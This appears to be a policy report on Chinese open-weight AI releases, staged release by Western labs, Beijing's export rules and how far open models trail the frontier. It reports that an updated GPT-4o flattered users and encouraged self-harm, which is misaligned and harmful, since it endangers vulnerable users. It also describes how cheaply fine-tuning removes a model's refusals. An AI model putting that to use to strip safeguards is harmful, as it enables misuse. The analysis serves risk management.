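# Chinese open-weight AI releases and the case for staged release by Western labs

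## Open weights, staged release and what DeepSeek did in January 2025

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run, study and alter the model without asking the developer. Chinese companies are among the main publishers of such models. Their best-known release is R1, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, which published the weights in January 2025 on the first day that outsiders could use the model. For very capable models, several groups of researchers instead recommend staged release, in which the developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if no serious problems appear. R1's release raised the question of what a Western lab gains by following that advice if a Chinese rival does not.

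### What a developer gives up

Most commercial models never leave the developer's servers. Customers use them through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. This report calls both kinds of use "API access". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the controls a developer keeps after such a release: updating the safety filters, monitoring use, revoking a customer's access, and shutting the system down.

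Publishing the weights ends all of that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but it does not stop a determined person who finds a surviving copy.

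The developer also cannot see what people do with those copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese lab Z.ai, suggests some substitutes, such as studying abuse of comparable hosted models and inferring how people use the downloadable ones. It concedes that these do not fully make up for the lack of direct monitoring.

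Releasing the weights weakens safeguards most. An external filter that blocks dangerous answers is useless once users run the model themselves, because they can leave it switched off. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more work to remove, usually through fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on chosen examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best independently tested defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never had, though a user can still paste that material into the prompt.

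The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled people to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier (the most capable models publicly known at a given date). But one such team can strip a model's safeguards and repost the result for everyone else. Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays large benefits. With the weights, researchers can inspect the model directly, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people whose languages the big companies neglect can adapt the model themselves.

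DeepSeek and many others call such models "open source". Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most of them, because the developers withhold the training code and data. The distinction matters little for questions of risk, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

### Staged release and restricted access

In an immediate release, a lab publishes a model's weights on the day the model first becomes available. In a staged release, it starts with API access and publishes the weights later, if no serious problem has appeared. A lab that fixes the publication date in advance and ignores what it learns in the meantime is therefore not making a staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) describes the closed period as time for finding out what the model can do and for further safety training, after which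 the developer publishes the weights only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

Restricted access is a different policy from staged release, though the two can look the same in the first weeks. Under restricted access, a lab offers a closed model to selected users first and has no plan to publish its weights. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to trusted cyber defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

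A Chinese release affects staged release and restricted access differently. Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model about as capable as one a Western lab is holding back. If the Western lab is halfway through a staged release, its delay no longer keeps the capability scarce, and every developer who wants downloadable weights now has a reason to build on the Chinese model, so the lab loses users it hoped to win. It can still use the delay to learn about its own model. A lab that restricts access was never competing for those users. Its selected customers lose their lead over everyone else, but only from the day the rival model appears, and any repairs defenders made before then remain in place.

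Staged release goes back to 2019, when OpenAI, citing the risk of misuse, published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first and the full model at the end of the year. The stages were based on model size and did not involve an API. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2's successors, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and sold access through an API. It did not publish a language model's weights again until gpt-oss in August 2025.

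Current advice is more exact about the conditions for release than about timing. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a University of California, Berkeley, document from the same month as R1, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) address developers who plan to publish weights for a model "above, at, or near" the frontier. They say these developers should first run a closed stage, with testing by people who try to make the model misbehave, and publish only after "a sufficient time period" without substantial risks or harms. They do not specify how long that is, except that models above the frontier need the longest and deepest evaluation. Their example is Grok-1, which Elon Musk's company xAI offered as a hosted service before publishing the weights, though they do not know what safety tests xAI ran in between.

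In the Berkeley profile, Barrett and colleagues allow a developer planning an open release to define the frontier as the best models already available for download, excluding closed ones. By that definition, each strong Chinese release raises the frontier, and a Western model that was beyond it may be level with it within a day. The lab could then justify a shorter evaluation, but not skipping the closed stage, because the advice covers models at the frontier as well as those beyond it.

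In their paper on open technical problems, Casper and colleagues treat staged release as a problem with much left to solve. They want developers to widen access gradually, watch for unexpected uses, and revise both the safeguards and the release plan before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Ordinary API access is a poor test of what will happen with open weights, because API customers usually cannot tamper with the model and downloaders can. One remedy is to offer fine-tuning through the API during the closed stage, normally without restricting the training examples, so that the developer can see the misuse that publication would invite.

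The paper also covers options between closed and fully open release. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's servers. This slows the model down, and nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. Hardware locking ties a model to certified chips. In another scheme, the developer would publish the model in encrypted form and only the developer could encrypt inputs for it, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of frontier size. For now, a staged release of a large model means offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later, and its value depends on how thoroughly the developer tests the model in between. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harm before release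 to see how dangerous it could become.

### The release of R1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and described it as on a par with o1, OpenAI's model for long step-by-step reasoning, in mathematics, code and reasoning tasks. That day it released the weights, a technical report and six smaller models distilled from R1, meaning trained to imitate it. All were under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also made R1 available that day on its chat site and through its API, at an API price of $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. It allowed customers to train their own models on R1's answers. The file history on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights, confirms the date with DeepSeek's entry "Release DeepSeek-R1" on 20 January.

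DeepSeek therefore had no period in which it could watch outsiders use R1 and change its mind. One could object that this period came earlier, because on 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) opened a preview called R1-Lite in its chat service, with the promise "Open-source models & API coming soon!" Two months of hosted use followed by open weights looks much like a staged release.

The case for counting the preview as a stage in R1's release is weak. The preview was a different model, and faults in one need not appear in the other. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the preview model had fewer parameters (another word for weights) than R1, which DeepSeek built on its large V3 base model. Access to the preview was also limited. It had no API, and *Reasoning Revealed*, in the same newsletter, reports a limit of 50 messages a day. DeepSeek also attached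 no condition to its promise of open weights, whereas the first stage of a staged release can end in a decision not to publish. DeepSeek may well have learned something from the preview about how people use a reasoning model, but R1 remains a clear case of immediate release.

A week later, on Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW attributed the sell-off to fear of competition from DeepSeek. A cheap and capable Chinese model would have been bad news for Nvidia's shareholders even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private, so the crash is weak evidence for or against releasing weights openly.

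### The argument against delay

R1 does lend itself to an argument against staged release in the West, which runs as follows:

1. Chinese labs publish the weights of their strong models at once.
2. They will go on doing so.
3. Their models are close to whatever a Western lab would hold back.
4. So a delay by a Western lab buys nothing.

The first and third steps are factual claims, and whether they hold can change within months. R1 supports the claim about immediate publication, but it is only one model. GLM-5.3 is a counterexample, because Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 and withheld the weights until 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). On closeness, Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. The second step is a forecast that depends on commercial choices and on government policy in Beijing,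 where a rule change may be imminent, according to analysts cited in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if the sole purpose of a delay is to keep a capability out of people's hands. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a good case, because a Western lab that withholds its weights protects nobody if people can already download equivalent ones from a Chinese company. Tse and colleagues reason similarly about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. They consider the added risk minimal where a model merely replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. The argument also needs "close" to mean "equal", because if the Chinese model is some months behind, the delay keeps the capability scarce for those months.

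The researchers who recommend staging mostly give another reason for it. Barrett and colleagues want a closed stage to see whether harms emerge, and Casper and colleagues want one so that the developer can correct its safeguards while it still can. OpenAI and Meta learned nothing from R1's publication about the faults in their own unreleased models.

A closed stage lets a lab fix faults peculiar to its own model, even if similar Chinese models are already public. Had GPT-4o been an open-weight model, a few weeks of hosted use would have let OpenAI find and repair the flattery and the encouragement of self-harm before publishing the weights. That repair would have been just as useful to people who downloaded the model, whatever Chinese labs had released. A sceptic can reply that a lab's findings are worth having only if acting on them would change what happens, and this does rule out some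 findings. If a lab discovers during the closed stage that its model is good at writing cyberattacks, and a Chinese model with the same skill is already public, attackers will use the Chinese one whatever the lab decides.

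## How Chinese labs release their models, and what Beijing supports

In 2025, Chinese labs mostly published their models' weights as soon as they released the models. DeepSeek did this with R1, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, with Kimi K2, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, with GLM-4.5. By the summer of 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai were holding back the weights of their flagship models for up to two weeks, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used, was keeping some of its best models closed.

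| Model (developer) | First available | Weights published | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | same day | MIT |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | same day | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | same day | modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | same day | MIT |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | not published | closed |
| Qwen 3.6, top version (Alibaba) | spring 2026 | not published | closed |
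| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 17 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | free to run and adapt; revenue share sought from outside hosts |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | July 2026, as a preview | by mid-August 2026 | revenue share sought from outside hosts |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026, to selected partners | 28 August 2026 | commercial use allowed; safety review for very large hosts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | independent deployment allowed |
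| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 2026 | not published | closed |

### Alibaba's mixed practice

Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps others closed. It published the Qwen3 family in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence about as permissive as R1's, but a few months later it sold access to the larger Qwen3-Max only through its API. It did the same with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason is commercial. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has the machines to serve users itself, and it wants to sell them its other services.

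With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba again published the weights of a "Max" model, but it now asked outside firms that host the model for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had already done. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026). Alibaba has therefore published the weights of one of the four top Qwen models in the table.

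This weakens the argument against delay, because a Western lab deciding whether to hold back its weights cannot assume that Alibaba will make its best model downloadable next month or at all.

### The short delays of 2026

Some delays came before the summer. AI Productivity, a small news site, listed half a dozen Chinese models whose weights were still unreleased in early April, in *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026). The labs said the models needed more work. In mid-June, customers of Z.ai's paid coding plan could use GLM-5.2 while its weights were still unavailable, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Neither site is a strong source, but the pattern they describe fits what the larger labs did openly from July on.

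Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to release the weights by the 27th. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) confirms that it did. Promising a fixed date is hard to reconcile with a staged release. Moonshot may have wanted time to prepare the files and the companies that would host them, though this is a guess. A safety reason is unlikely, because Z.ai appears to have been the first Chinese lab to give one, some weeks later.

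On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. In the model card, Z.ai writes that the cyber skill "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model after its basic training. But Axios also reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so presumably Z.ai wanted the skill but got more of it than it had planned.

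In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay on safety grounds. He also saw this as a sign that risk management for open weights in China was maturing. Concordia and Z.ai jointly wrote the 2026 framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, so his praise should carry somewhat less weight. His claim that there was no earlier case is easier to trust, since a single counterexample would refute it.

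It is unclear how much the two weeks achieved. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and downloaders can remove it cheaply. Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month.

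According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the licence also requires any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual turnover to pass a safety review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This requirement covers the big cloud companies but almost no one a security team would worry about.

GLM-5.3 comes closer to a staged release than any earlier Chinese flagship model. Z.ai cited safety for delaying publication, gave a few outsiders early access, and used the delay for testing. It is unclear whether a bad result would have stopped publication, because the company announced the length of the delay in advance and published on schedule.

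The day before those weights appeared, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Zhipu had announced a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and released its weights at the same time. People had already been trying the model under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. An anonymous trial like this can give a developer some of what a closed stage would, and the developer can drop the model quietly if the trial goes badly. Official launch dates may therefore make Chinese releases look more abrupt than they are.

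Moonshot made its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, available in its apps and API from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports this order without attributing it to safety. It also reports that Huawei had announced support for running the model on Huawei chips. A twelve-day gap makes that sort of preparation easier.

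As a safety measure, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data before anyone outside the company could use the model. "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model still scored more than twice as high as the previous one. A model that is good at programming seems to acquire much of its hacking skill even without such material.

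These cases mean the first premise needs rewording. Moonshot and Z.ai now publish the weights of their strongest models within about two weeks of launch, and Alibaba publishes its strongest only sometimes. A Chinese delay of ten or fourteen days changes little for a Western lab that was planning to wait six months. The delay matters more as a precedent, because Z.ai has publicly accepted that a model can be too capable to publish on the first day.

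### Why labs give their weights away

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, uses the episode to explain why giving away such a model can be good business. American export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. A lab that cannot serve everyone can publish the weights and let companies with spare computing capacity serve the remaining users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 for this reason. Moonshot could meanwhile keep selling subscriptions and API access.

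The revenue-sharing terms make the arrangement even more attractive. Users may download K3 and adapt it for their own research or products at no charge, while Moonshot seeks a share of revenue from firms that sell access to it. If those firms pay, Moonshot earns money without supplying the computers that run the model.

Chinese labs also benefit from adoption itself. Webster points out that DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups how an open release can attract investors and staff. Xinhua, a state news agency with an interest in promoting Chinese models, cites Hugging Face figures that put them at 41% of the site's downloads over the past year. It also reports that Singapore's national AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen. Developers who build on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese cloud services, which gives Alibaba in particular a reason to publish at least its second-best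 models.

None of these motives guarantees that the practice will last. The chip shortage affects start-ups most, and Alibaba, which has the most machines of its own, has most often kept its top model closed. If Moonshot or Z.ai obtained enough computing power to serve everyone, they would have one less reason to publish their weights. The same motives explain why the delays are short. A start-up that has run out of capacity loses customers every week until others can host its model.

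### What the state endorses and what it provides

China's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 made "open source and openness" one of its four basic principles. Webster notes that its drafters could not have been thinking of large language models, because the Google paper that made them possible had appeared only days before. The phrase then meant open-source development in general and the sharing of advances between sectors. Officials now also use it for open weights.

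The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy, backs open-source communities and calls for incentives for their contributors. It also encourages universities to count open-source work towards student credits and staff assessments. The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) call for carrying out AI Plus in full, which gives these aims several more years of official backing.

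Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the same week Moonshot unveiled K3, that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that Beijing had settled its position on open source, but Webster disagrees. The line belonged to the first of four "views" on AI, and the second called for stronger risk awareness and for AI that is secure and controllable. The speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the pairing as an old formula, in which the leadership insists on both development and security and decides later how to balance them.

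Most of this is endorsement. University credit for open-source work is a real incentive, but it is aimed at students and lecturers and would do little to influence Moonshot's board. At the Shanghai conference, China also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and several regional cooperation centres, which may create users for Chinese models but would not add new models. Nothing in the 2017 plan, the AI Plus plan or Xi's speech requires companies to publish weights, and a lab could stop doing so without breaking any rule.

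### The talks on curbing access, and the October draft

The Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on overseas access to Chinese models while Xi was praising openness. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, cites three people familiar with meetings held over the previous month, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said that the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. The restrictions might cover only future models, and it was unclear when, or whether, they would take effect.

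Fear of American models was part of the background to the talks. Two sources described officials as deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. The article also mentions a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts that proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Basic tools would need a simple filing, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. The talks continued after Xi's speech. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry was still consulting AI and chip firms. Moonshot published K3's weights six days later.

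The rules Beijing then proposed were milder than the July reports suggested. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports, with 23 additions in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. Its reasons for the proposed controls included the danger of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

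The exemption for online services writes into law the usual view that hosted access is safer than handing over the model. The controls don't cover a foreigner who uses a Chinese model on a Chinese company's servers, but they may cover a company that hands over the model itself. Publishing weights makes the model available to the whole world, so it matters a great deal how the controls treat open releases.

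The draft favours open-source releases but leaves room for state control. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says that technology already in the public domain through open source is exempt. This protects R1 and K3, whose weights are already public, but cannot by itself cover a new model whose weights have not yet been released. Such a model would depend on the promised automatic licensing of open-source releases described in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If licensing is automatic, the lab loses little more than time spent on paperwork, but the state gains a procedure that it could later tighten for one class of models without passing a new law.

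The draft's strictest category resembles the top of the experts' tiers. It would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. A researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that "important" large models fall into the restricted category, where export needs permission. A commercial chatbot is unlikely to contain state secrets, so the ban would probably not cover Kimi or GLM. Whether they would need export permission depends largely on which models the ministries classify as important.

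The first results favoured the labs. Companies had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, reports that MiniMax's registration covers some forthcoming models as well as recent ones. It quotes a start-up founder who said that firms had previously had to guess the limits and so had been cautious abroad. The CCTV-linked account has an interest in calming foreign customers, but Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, also suggests that labs can still release models.

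The consultation ended on 15 November, and Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max the same month. The draft need not have influenced the decision to keep the model closed. Alibaba had kept top models closed well before the draft, and its interest in cloud customers explains the decision well enough.

### What might make Beijing intervene

The second premise, that Chinese labs will keep publishing their models, therefore depends on officials who can stop a release but have so far chosen not to. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers that these officials found the risks of publishing models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 tolerable, and considers what could change their minds.

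Webster doubts that Beijing would ban open models to stop dissidents from using them to organise against the Communist Party, a use that observers often predict. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks, the models are trained to observe some political discipline, and running the best ones at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. A dissident with such a machine would still have to reach the public through platforms that the state watches closely.

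Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger. A catastrophe caused by a Chinese open model could damage China's own systems and bring international blame, as Covid did. But Webster thinks a high score on a hacking benchmark would not be enough to alarm Beijing. Anthropic used a new model, a team of experts and an enormous amount of computing power to make its well-known vulnerability discoveries. An attacker would need similar resources and a motive to attack China, and would have to lack a better tool. States such as the United States have other ways into Chinese networks. This argument is persuasive about governments but less so about criminals, who gain most when expert skills become widely available. The ministry's mention of malicious code in October suggests officials take the danger seriously, even if they responded with a licensing scheme.

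A demonstration that a model could help someone create a new pathogen might have a stronger effect. Even then, Beijing could order labs to filter training data or strengthen refusals while letting them keep publishing their models. Chinese regulation already covers training as well as the finished service, so officials could enforce such an order.

Webster's last consideration is timing. American labs are ahead, so officials in Beijing can expect a dangerous new behaviour to appear first in an American model, and may believe they would have time to block a Chinese release or demand changes to it. If they believe this, whether the second premise holds depends partly on the actions of Western labs. Beijing would consider what American labs find in their closed models, and how much of it they publish, when deciding whether the next Chinese model may be downloaded.

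## How far Chinese open models trail the American frontier

Beijing can expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in American models only while American labs are ahead. The argument against delay depends on that lead being small, because its third premise is that Chinese models are close to whatever a Western lab would hold back. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025, days after R1 came out. In it he estimated the lead and explained what sustains it. He wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip sales to China, and did not discuss staged release or open weights.

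### Amodei's estimate

Amodei was more interested in V3, the base model for R1, than in R1. V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less to train. The main comparison was with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained nine to twelve months earlier but still did notably better on many tests.

Amodei thought V3's low cost was normal, though it had startled people. As labs find more efficient methods, the cost of training a model to a given level falls, by Amodei's guess about fourfold a year. A model as good as the American ones of a year before should therefore cost a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker than those models, a gap equal to about a factor of two in training cost, so its expected cost halves again. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much was therefore on trend.

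R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for right answers, as OpenAI had already done with o1. Labs had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

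Amodei expected the lead to depend on chips from then on. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American lab had. Export controls could stop Chinese labs from getting millions.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial reason to play down R1. But his estimate of a seven-to-ten-month lag, which he made on other grounds, is close to the lag that falling costs would produce. If costs fall fourfold a year, a lab with half its rival's computing power would reach any given level six months later, and a lab with a third would reach it about nine and a half months later.

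### Later measurements

The gap is usually measured by the lag, which is how many months earlier a closed model reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so in practice this is the lag of Chinese models.

The research group Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did the same for Epoch with hacking skill alone. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and a second model followed in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute published its own hacking comparison that July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most recent figures come from the machine-learning writer Sebastian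 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Measured by | Published | Open model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | average of the leaders | general | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | average of the leaders since January | general | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
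| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 therefore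 has about a 93% chance.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one of these attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so Chinese labs seem to have narrowed the gap in hacking.

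### Why the figures differ

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models two months older, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so cherry-picking is an unlikely explanation.

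The same split appears across a wider set of tests. On 17 benchmarks compared in spring 2026, the best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, or very similar ones, without making them as good at anything else. Some of the private gap may be due to testing errors, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented machines and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, so its eight-month estimate should not have this problem.

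The lag also depends on the date at which it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in those 29 days. Measured at its API launch in October, the lag would have been 52 days. The choice of date may also explain the figures for GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as level with closed models from 6 to 7 months before, apparently counting back from October. The weights were seven weeks old by then, so the lag at release would have been about five months. That roughly agrees with Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who wrote in September that models with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived five months after it was announced.

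Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GLM-5.1 scores 149.9, practically level with GPT-5, which came out exactly eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released two weeks after GLM-5.1, scores 151.6, which is enough to pass GPT-5, so its lag is measured from a more recent closed model. But the uncertainty range around each Chinese score is about ten points wide, so Kimi K2.6 may not be better than GLM-5.1.

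A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in skill if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI counts the gains from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking skill it has seen. GLM-5.2 appeared two months later and was "four months behind" because it matched a model from February. On ExploitBench, where models try to build the most powerful attack they can from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI recorded 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

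For misuse, though, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores. CAISI tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account doesn't get that version of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, but can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals.

The figures in the table also exclude models that American labs have not announced. Raschka notes that these labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab finishes a model two months before announcing it, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but no one can download them yet.

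A Western lab deciding what to hold back should give more weight to private tests and long tasks, because they are closer to real use. Chinese models have usually trailed by four to eight months on these, although Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its Intelligence Index on launch day, three points below the best closed model. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time, which may account for part of the wider gap.

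### Did the crossover end?

Amodei expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end soon, but it has lasted nearly two years so far. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier when it came out, the number of days since OpenAI first previewed o1. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

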